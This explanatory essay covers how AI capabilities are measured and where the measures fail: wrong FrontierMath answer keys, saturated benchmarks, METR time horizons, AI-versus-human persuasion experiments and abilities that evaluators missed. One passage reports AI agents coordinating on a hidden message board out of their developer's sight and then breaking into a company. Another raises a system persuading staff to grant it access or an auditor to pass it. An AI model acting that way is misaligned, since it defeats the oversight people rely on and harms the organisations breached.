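Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Each problem had to be unpublished, so that no system could look up the solution, and have an answer that a program could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix. A guess made without doing the mathematics was meant to have less than a 1% chance of being right. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

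Tiers 1 to 3 of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When the benchmark launched, no model solved more than 2% of the problems.

A model taking the test can run code, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer matches the key and none otherwise. Nobody has to read its reasoning, so the test is easy to grade, but nobody will notice if the model's reasoning is right and the key is wrong.

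### From 5% to 42%

Besiroglu and colleagues had mathematicians review a random sample of problems a second time and found that about one in 20 needed correcting. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated a 7% error rate for the original release and assumed 10% to be cautious.

Both figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of these were real errors, but held back new scores until people had thoroughly reviewed the flags. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five more from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4. In total, it corrected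 or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

Part of the gap between 5% and 42% may come from different definitions of an error, and the early reviewers sampled an earlier version of the set. But reviewing such problems is also very hard. A reviewer who has the problem writer's solution will be tempted to follow it, mistakes included, because solving the problem from scratch could take a day or more. A model can attempt the same problem many times without seeing the solution. If its attempts keep agreeing with each other but not with the key, a reviewer should recheck the problem.

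The flags also saved labour. At one working day per problem, a mathematician would need about a year and a half to recheck all 350, but less than six months to recheck a third of them. She would also know where to look, since a disagreement is usually about a particular step. Critics gave judges the same kind of help in the programming experiments, and the help from the flags is good evidence that AI assistance can keep human judgment reliable.

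However, a review that checks only the questions where models disagree with the answer key will miss mistakes that the models share with the question's author. The errors that remain would then be the ones AI systems share with people, and these raise the systems' scores because wrong answers are marked correct.

### Higher scores, much the same ranking

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores were higher on the corrected test, though models ranked similarly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. For the old version, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% and 38% for the best model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Fable 5 is a newer model, so the corrections account for only some of the difference.

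Flawed problems could account for many of the points systems missed on the old Tiers 1 to 3. If no system could score on a flawed problem, the highest possible score was about 57%, and a system that scored 50% had solved about 87% of the sound problems. The true share is probably lower, because systems could still have given the recorded answer to some flawed problems.

The errors also misled Epoch about what models couldn't do. In October 2025, it counted 165 of 290 problems (57%) that at least one model had solved at least once. It estimated that even rerunning those models indefinitely would keep the total below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were out of reach. Given what the audit later found, many of those problems were probably unsolved because the question or the recorded answer was wrong.

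Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* had already recorded two smaller faults in January 2026, in a test of 48 private problems worth about two percentage points each. One was in the grading program, and regrading gave the point to five OpenAI models. The other was a problem that Epoch had misstated. Epoch reran every model that had scored above 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version. Those two therefore gained about four points on any model that had solved neither problem. Epoch also found that several models had been correctly answering a public sample problem as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different question.

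### Why key errors hurt the best systems most

If a test has 100 problems and ten of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 90, like the chess program that was always right but agreed with its judges only 90% of the time. The table shows how many marks systems of different ability lose through their own mistakes and how many they lose through errors in the answer key, assuming that no system ever gives one of the wrong recorded answers.

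| Sound problems solved | Marks lost by own mistakes | Marks lost to the key | Share of losses due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

For the weakest system, the key is a minor nuisance. For the strongest, almost every apparent failure is the examiner's.

Wrong keys can also put systems in the wrong order, as the panel's labels did in the scan example. Let e be the share of wrong keys, a the share of sound problems a system solves, and m the share of wrong keys that it matches by making the same mistake as the author. Its score is

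(1 − e)a + em.

A perfect system scores 1 − e, because its m is zero. A weaker system overtakes it if em is larger than (1 − e)(1 − a). If 10% of the keys are wrong, a system that solves 95% of the sound problems must match more than 45% of the wrong answers in the key to overtake it, and one that solves 99% must match more than 9%. A system that solves half could never overtake it, since it would have to match 450% of the wrong answers. Errors in the key therefore have little effect on the ranking of mediocre systems but scramble the ranking at the top. That fits what Epoch saw in June, when most of the models it had tested were still well below a perfect score.

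A system could share an author's mistake because both learned it from the same textbook, or because the system had seen the answer key. The second is a concern with FrontierMath, since OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch checks for it by comparing scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on the rest. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

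Errors in the answer key are a better way to detect memorisation. The chance of matching an answer by guessing is below 1%, so a system that matches several wrong ones has almost certainly seen the key or repeated the problem writers' reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 52% already rules out wholesale copying, because a model that had memorised the solutions would have scored close to 100% on the problems OpenAI holds, including those with wrong answers in the key.

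### Errors in two other tests

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 expert questions in many subjects. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the recorded answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers partly confirmed this.

The way they chose questions increased the share of wrong answer keys. They first put each submission to leading models and kept the ones the models got wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps all 50 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Stronger models would raise it further. If they correctly answered 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

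SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can repair 500 real faults in published programs, using test cases as the answer key. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had test cases that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty test cases lower scores and exposure in training raises them, and the final score doesn't show how large either effect is.

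### Running out of questions

Someone can always correct an answer key, but a valid test that every leading system passes has little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which would be one miss among 41 private problems, so a stronger system could improve by only one problem.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes most expert-written tests as text-only tasks that a program can easily grade and a human expert can do in several hours. Epoch considers this approach obsolete. Its leading example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed hard for a long time but no longer distinguishes the best models. SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* adds that writing hard questions with clean, simple answers is getting harder,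 and that few new tests are likely to last more than a year.

The person who writes a question has to know the answer, which limits how hard the question can be. But she can spend a month on a problem that the system must solve in a day. In some subjects, though not in law or history, she can also choose an answer first and build a question around it, which lets her write some questions she couldn't solve herself.

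A saturated test still gives a lower bound on a system's capability. Astra can solve nearly all of the Tier 4 problems, and its results on harder tests won't change that. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* seems right to treat saturation as less alarming than it looks.

### Answers that no key can mark

Experts have to judge written proofs, medical advice and legal briefs, which is slow and gives coarse marks. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to review proofs written by AI. Reviewing one proof normally takes half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard journals use to accept a paper with small revisions. Some proofs were so close to this line that the final scores were uncertain. The standard also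 doesn't distinguish between two proofs that both pass, even if one is much better.

HealthBench, published by OpenAI in May 2025, tested whether physicians could still improve on models' answers. Physicians wrote marking criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, and a model applied the criteria. OpenAI then showed physicians its models' answers and asked them to write better ones. The physicians improved on answers from September 2024 models, but their versions of answers from April 2025 models scored no higher than the originals on this test.

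The result shows a problem for the test. Physicians came up with the marking criteria, so an answer that was better in a way they hadn't thought of would earn no marks for it. And if physicians can no longer write a better answer, they are unlikely to write criteria that separate the next two generations of models. The result doesn't show that the newer models were better than doctors at medicine, because physicians don't normally write chat replies, and the criteria reward what a thorough written answer should contain, which a model can supply easily.

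Experts can choose between two answers more easily than they can grade them, but showing a preference takes many comparisons when the answers are close in quality. By the same statistical standard as for forecasters, about 200 comparisons are enough if experts pick the better answer 60% of the time. If they pick it 52% of the time, it takes about 4,900. If they can't tell which answer is better and choose at random, no number of comparisons is enough.

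### Tasks that take people days

METR tried to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring a task's difficulty as the time skilled people need to complete it. It estimates this time for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

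METR gets this figure by fitting the same S-shaped curve that psychological testing uses, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. In its simplest form, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

P = h / (h + t).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. By August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described the measure as already saturated.

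The difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Suppose a suite has only five tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, each about 20 hours long, and the model completes nearly everything shorter. Its estimated horizon then depends heavily on those five. Applying the formula to them alone gives a horizon of about 13 hours for two successes, 30 for three and 80 for four, while five successes set no upper limit. A model that really has a 50% chance on each task will complete at least four of the five about one time in five, so luck alone could make a 20-hour horizon look like 80 hours.

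People can still do these tasks and check most of the results, so the limit here is mainly money. Suppose METR wanted 50 tasks that each take a month of work, or 160 hours, and had three people do each one to measure how long it takes. At $100 an hour, that would cost $2.4 million before any model was tested, and the tasks might become too easy for the models before people finished them.

### Replacing the answer key

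Epoch AI's most ambitious proposal is to test models on questions that nobody has yet answered. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. Epoch runs each model four times on each problem, and counts a solution in its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. These problems have no recorded answers that could be wrong, but the checking program can still contain mistakes, which is presumably why Epoch requires a mathematician's confirmation.

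Such unsolved problems measure ability only coarsely. Most attempts fail, and because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, a failure could mean that the system is weak or that the problem is nearly impossible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra scored 3% on a similar set of problems studied by Paul Erdős. Few questions fall in difficulty between the problems people have solved, with a score of 98%, and the unsolved ones, with a score of 3%. Each problem can also be used only once, because after somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training.

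Tasks with no best possible answer do better on this point. Epoch's examples include writing programs that solve scheduling and similar puzzles, and making existing numerical software run faster. Scores can keep rising past a human reference result, so they still separate systems that are all better than people. Anyone can measure a result without knowing the best possible one, as with the haulage firm's route, but high scores on such tasks may be weak evidence of ability at work that is harder to check.

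Contests between systems remove the ceiling in the same way, as the chess engines showed, and Epoch wants long runs of card games that demand planning. For written work, it proposes entering AI systems in competitions that people already judge. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students', and Epoch found that this went smoothly. It wonders whether a system could win a short-story prize or a best-paper award. The Olympiad judges had decades of practice and knew the solutions, but a prize committee choosing among papers better than its members could write would be in the same position as the grandmasters.

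Examiners can also generate questions whose answers they know by construction. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product gets rapidly harder as the numbers grow. An examiner can therefore set a factoring question far beyond her own ability, with an answer key that can't be wrong, and add digits whenever the systems catch up. Few valuable skills resemble factoring, however. Inserting a fault into a sound program and asking a system to find it is closer to real work. The examiner knows where the fault is and can make each new one subtler. But she can only insert faults that she, or a tool she trusts, can come up with, and a system that had surpassed her might be most valuable for finding faults she couldn't have come up with.

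## Measuring persuasion beyond the best human persuaders

Evaluators can measure persuasion without an answer key by recording whether people changed their minds, even if they don't know why the words worked. But a person's opinion can move only so far in one sitting, which limits how much persuasive skill this test can measure.

### How a persuasion study works

Researchers recruit people online and ask them to rate their agreement with a statement, such as one about taxes or immigration, from 0 to 100. They randomly split the participants into two groups. The treated group reads a persuasive message or talks to a persuader for a few minutes, while the control group gets no message or chats about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the treated group averages 62 and the control group 52, the effect is 10 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average,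 so the researchers can attribute the gap to the persuader rather than to the week's news or the kind of people who signed up.

This method works even when listeners are poor judges of accuracy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, fact-checked persuaders' claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners could not have graded the persuaders' honesty, but their ratings still showed which persuaders had shifted their views.

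### Three ceilings

The scale ends at 100, so someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. Researchers try to avoid this problem by choosing topics with moderate support, but it still affects people who already agree. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), contains a clear example. People took a quiz with two possible answers to each question while a persuader steered them towards the right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

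| Persuader steers towards | Follow Claude | Follow a human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

Claude's advantage was similar for right and wrong answers: it multiplied the odds that someone would comply by about 1.4 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. In percentage points, its lead looks three times as large for wrong answers, because the 100% limit hides much of its advantage for right ones. Odds give a fairer comparison because they can keep growing as a percentage nears 100.

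People also differ in whether they will change their minds at all. Suppose that, on some topic, 60% of listeners will not change their minds and the other 40% will move by at most 30 points. No persuader can then have an average effect above 12 points. One who moves 95% of the persuadable listeners by the full 30 points scores 11.4, and one who moves all of them that far scores 12. A third persuader who could have done the same in half the time also scores 12, so a study that measured only the average effect on this audience could not tell her from the second, however many people took part.

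Exposure is also short, typically one message of about 200 words or a conversation of around ten minutes. A persuader who needs a month to earn someone's trust would therefore look no better in these studies than one who could never earn it.

### How many people it takes

Even below the ceiling, small differences between persuaders are expensive to detect. If each persuader has her own randomly assigned audience, the number of people needed in each group is about

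n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the difference between the two persuaders' effects. This is the formula for comparing forecasters, doubled because each group's average has its own error. If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, s would be about 29. With s at 28, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,100 people per group, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 12,300. The 11.4 and 12 in the example above differ by 0.6, which would take about 34,000.

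Comparisons with people cost the most because every conversation needs a human persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, and their conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. At those rates, 12,300 conversations would cost about £400,000 in canvassers' pay alone.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by adjusting for each person's first rating. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting removes 64% of the variance, and the two figures fall to about 1,100 and 4,400. Hackenburg and colleagues made this adjustment and aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader. Their margins of error, about 1.5 points either way, imply that they could reliably detect a gap of about 2 points. Their sample was large enough to distinguish AI from people in their experiments, but too small to distinguish two persuaders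 who differ by 1 point.

### From single messages to conversations

Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led most of the large studies. The earliest suggested that AI persuasion would soon level off as models grew. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 25,982 Americans each read one message, or none, on one of ten political issues. People and 24 language models of very different sizes wrote the messages. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and each doubling in size added about 0.9. Curves that flattened faster fitted the data better. The best of them predicted that a model with 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion. No model significantly beat the human messages.

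Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which the best models already did perfectly. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), put the ceiling at about 12 points, but warned that models trained specifically to persuade might exceed it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested conversations instead of single messages. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations moved opinion more than single messages from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Size again helped only a little, with ten times the computing adding 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their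 later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the 3.2 points added by a hundred times the computing.

To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had the first model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for freely available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tried, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's values. When they combined every feature that helped, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In those conversations, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

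Many people had expected personal data to be the source of superhuman persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had its opponents' personal information, their odds of moving towards its view were 81.7% higher than for people who debated a human. If half of the people debating a human had moved towards their opponent's view, about 65% of those debating GPT-4 with this information would have done so. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance.

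Larger experiments have not found much benefit from personal data. The *Science* study tried three ways of using it and gained 0.4 points on average. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that tailored messages did no better than generic ones, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found much the same. Personal data may have been more useful in Salvi's debates, but it is also hard to measure the size of an advantage with a sample of 820.

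As late as December 2025, the average across studies showed no advantage for AI over human persuaders. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the two, or about half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 28.

### Debate champions and canvassers

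Those comparisons mostly didn't show how AI would do against the best human persuaders. In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to find them. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited the top performers back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics and prepare for about eight hours on full pay. A third group of 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All three groups competed for a top prize of £1,000.

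| Persuader | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could see its instructions and what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. The last row compares them with AI in the same experiment, and by that measure they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. Their own results improved by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 1.5, so the study was too small to show whether coaching helped.

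Hackenburg and colleagues also held the AI to the debaters' pace and length. Debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

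Even if the AI's advantage is only that it types faster, speed is part of what a system can do, just as it is part of a chess player's strength under a clock. A campaign that uses AI to text voters gets that speed too. The slowed AI's results suggest that its individual arguments were no better than a champion's. The finding is also limited to text conversations between strangers, and the researchers accept that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better.

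This verification didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the arguments. Even if a panel of debating judges had marked the AI down for overwhelming its listeners with facts, the listeners' ratings would still have put it first.

### Money, signatures and books

Participants give up little by choosing a rating, and they may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave people a £1 bonus after a conversation and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Canvassers from the same firm as before, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

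Donations have a ceiling too, since nobody could give more than the £1. Raising the limit would help, but people may behave differently with money they were just given than with their own.

Actions also don't simply follow opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between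 changing opinions and getting signatures.

Changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra petition signatures came mostly from people who already did. A supporter who starts at 95 has almost no room to move up the opinion scale, but she can still sign. A persuader who is excellent at getting supporters to act could score close to zero on the standard measure of opinion change.

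Product choices avoid the problem in another way, because most people would not choose a given product without persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people picked one of five books, so 20% would have picked a sponsored one by chance. In the most effective condition, 61% did, which leaves room for a better persuader to score higher.

### How long the effects last

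A short study can also overstate an effect that soon fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 21%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The researchers also gave participants from the donation experiment a new £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

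AI's lead over expert persuaders persists but is small after several months. The effect of repeated conversations is unknown. It might accumulate, or people might grow wary, as they did in Liu and colleagues' quiz, where Claude's influence declined over successive questions.

### What researchers can't ethically try

Participants in all these experiments had consented and could leave, and the stakes were a £1 bonus, a signature or a book. Nobody can ethically test whether an AI could talk a lonely person out of her savings over six months, or persuade someone to join a monastery, the earlier example of a skill at which a system might still be worse than people.

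The *Science* study's closest test of manipulation was telling one model to use made-up information. The model made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. That is mildly reassuring about lying in a ten-minute political chat, but it provides little evidence about threats, flattery or a long false friendship. Criminals don't need approval from an ethics committee, so results from consenting participants give a lower bound on what a criminal could do with such a system.

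Privacy and safety concerns also limit what outsiders can check. Hackenburg and colleagues released enough data to reproduce their 2026 results, but only 24 example conversations. They withheld the rest because the transcripts contain personal information, and because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

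OpenAI's first safety framework, a beta version, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's written arguments were no more persuasive overall than those of professional writers, but were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of the model's text "medium" by a narrow margin and that of its voice low.

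In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as killing or seriously injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

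The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework no longer listed persuasion even as a risk for further research. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version, and noted that other companies' frameworks lacked it. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different change, the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models. That change also matters for persuasion, because further training made models much more persuasive in the *Science* study.

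OpenAI's reason is defensible for political messages, whose effects are modest and fade. It is weaker for a system that talks an employee into giving it access, or an auditor into passing it. The framework still mentions social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack) under a research category for autonomous systems. But the experiments in which AI beat the debate champions began six months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and a developer that had kept testing would have had its own record of when its models surpassed the champions.

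### Hidden skill, or little left to find?

The evidence that AI persuasion has little room left to improve comes mostly from attempts to improve it. Larger models added a point or two, personal data added less than one, and picking the best of many replies barely improved commercial models. The AI's lead over champions also seems to depend on the volume of facts, which listeners have to read. In the 2026 study, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, and going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If each roughly threefold increase added the same amount, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, or 5,900 words at the same length per claim. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take about 24 minutes, longer than most of the conversations lasted.

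However, the ceilings that researchers reported have kept rising. The estimate rose from 12 points for single messages to 15.9 for conversations, though the two studies used different countries and topics. Coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, while AI moved the same sort of audience by nearly 14, so listeners could clearly be persuaded further than skilled humans persuaded them. Claude Opus 4.6 also did best consistently, which would be surprising if every model had reached the same ceiling. AI's lead was widest among people who had the most room to move. It was 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 among those three quarters of the way up.

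The second body of evidence is stronger on whether AI persuasion is superhuman, because the studies detected it despite the ceilings. The first is fairly convincing evidence that a much better persuader may not be possible in a single short text conversation about policy. We can't extend that finding to donations, signatures or relationships that last for months, because the strategy that worked best for changing opinions worked worst for getting signatures, and nobody has tested the long relationships.

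Evaluators could learn more by having two AI persuaders argue opposite sides to the same listener, who starts near 50 and so can move either way. A persuader would then gain only by outdoing a strong rival, as chess engines do, and the score would record which way the listener moved, whether or not she ended up right. But evaluators would still learn nothing from listeners who won't move, and couldn't tell whether a better persuader could have moved them.

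## Capabilities that evaluators did not think or know how to test

Every test described so far began with somebody thinking of an ability and a way to measure it. Evaluators can miss an ability because they didn't think to look for it, used a poor method, or saw it but didn't know enough to recognise it. In each case, their results are the same as they would be for a system without the ability.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

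OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and its own tests showed the model failing at simple multiplication. *NN Inner Monologue*, by the writer Gwern, recounts how early users, including players of a text-adventure game built on the model, found a way around this by July. They set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time, and GPT-3 began to get answers right without any change to the model itself.

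Gwern suggests that such a model can keep intermediate results only in the text it has already written, so it does badly when it has to answer at once. It also has to get every step right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per step, it solves the problem 95% of the time, so a prompt that makes each step easier can improve the score more than a much larger model would.

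Academic researchers published the technique in early 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting. *Impact of Let's think step by step is all you need* cites a later result in which adding an instruction to think step by step raised the score of a model with 175 billion parameters from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on another. Evaluators had already been testing arithmetic, but with a method that didn't bring out the ability.

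Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and suggests that evaluators may be unable to assess capabilities reliably before release. Gwern reports that users discovered chain-of-thought prompting in only about two months, and that academic groups then rediscovered it several times. Much of the 19-month delay therefore happened because researchers did not read what hobbyists were writing.

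The trick was also easy to miss on a small budget. Google's *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022) reports that the trick let models of about 100 billion parameters solve problems they couldn't solve with standard prompts, but that smaller models gained little from it. An evaluator who first tried it on a small model to save money would probably have dropped it.

Evaluators also underestimated GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows. It scored 5% in April 2024 and 100% with Project Naptime in June, again a delay of about two months. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some agent tasks the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version. If so, someone who compares a carefully prompted old model with a carelessly prompted new one could easily rank them in the wrong order.

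More testing with the same method would not have helped. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to answer 1,000 long multiplications immediately, and the model gets none right. She can be 95% confident that its success rate on immediate answers is below about 0.3%, but she has learned almost nothing about its success rate when it writes out the steps.

### Abilities that nobody had listed

Evaluators had at least thought to test arithmetic, but researchers seem to have discovered one of GPT-3's most important abilities, learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, only after OpenAI had trained the model (Bowman, 2023). In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman explains that developers can predict how well a larger model will continue a piece of text, but not which skills it will gain. He compares paying for a larger model to "buying a mystery box".

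Users found other abilities after release. Gwern's *GPT-3* describes one user who got the model to give a source's web address with each answer, making it a rough search engine. Incidents can also reveal unexpected behaviour. According to Notes from the Circus' *Depth, Not Kind*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had been coordinating on a hidden message board before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI had noticed only fragments of this.

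An evaluator can start listing capabilities to test by looking at human jobs, exams and known crimes. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such lists are enough, because AI systems learn from different material than people do, and in different ways. They suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. The theorems on finite tests assume that the evaluator knows which task she is testing, so they don't cover capabilities she hasn't thought of.

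### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Anyone who can multiply could confirm GPT-3's hidden ability, but only people with special knowledge can recognize some abilities. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, was far stronger than any human by the time its makers described it in *Science* in 2018. Its results showed how strong it was but not what it knew about chess.

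*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) searched the program's network for concepts that chess players already use, and found many of them. That method can't find ideas that players have no name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method that can in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), almost five years after the *Science* paper.

AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play, and its network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a set of weights, v, such that

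v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

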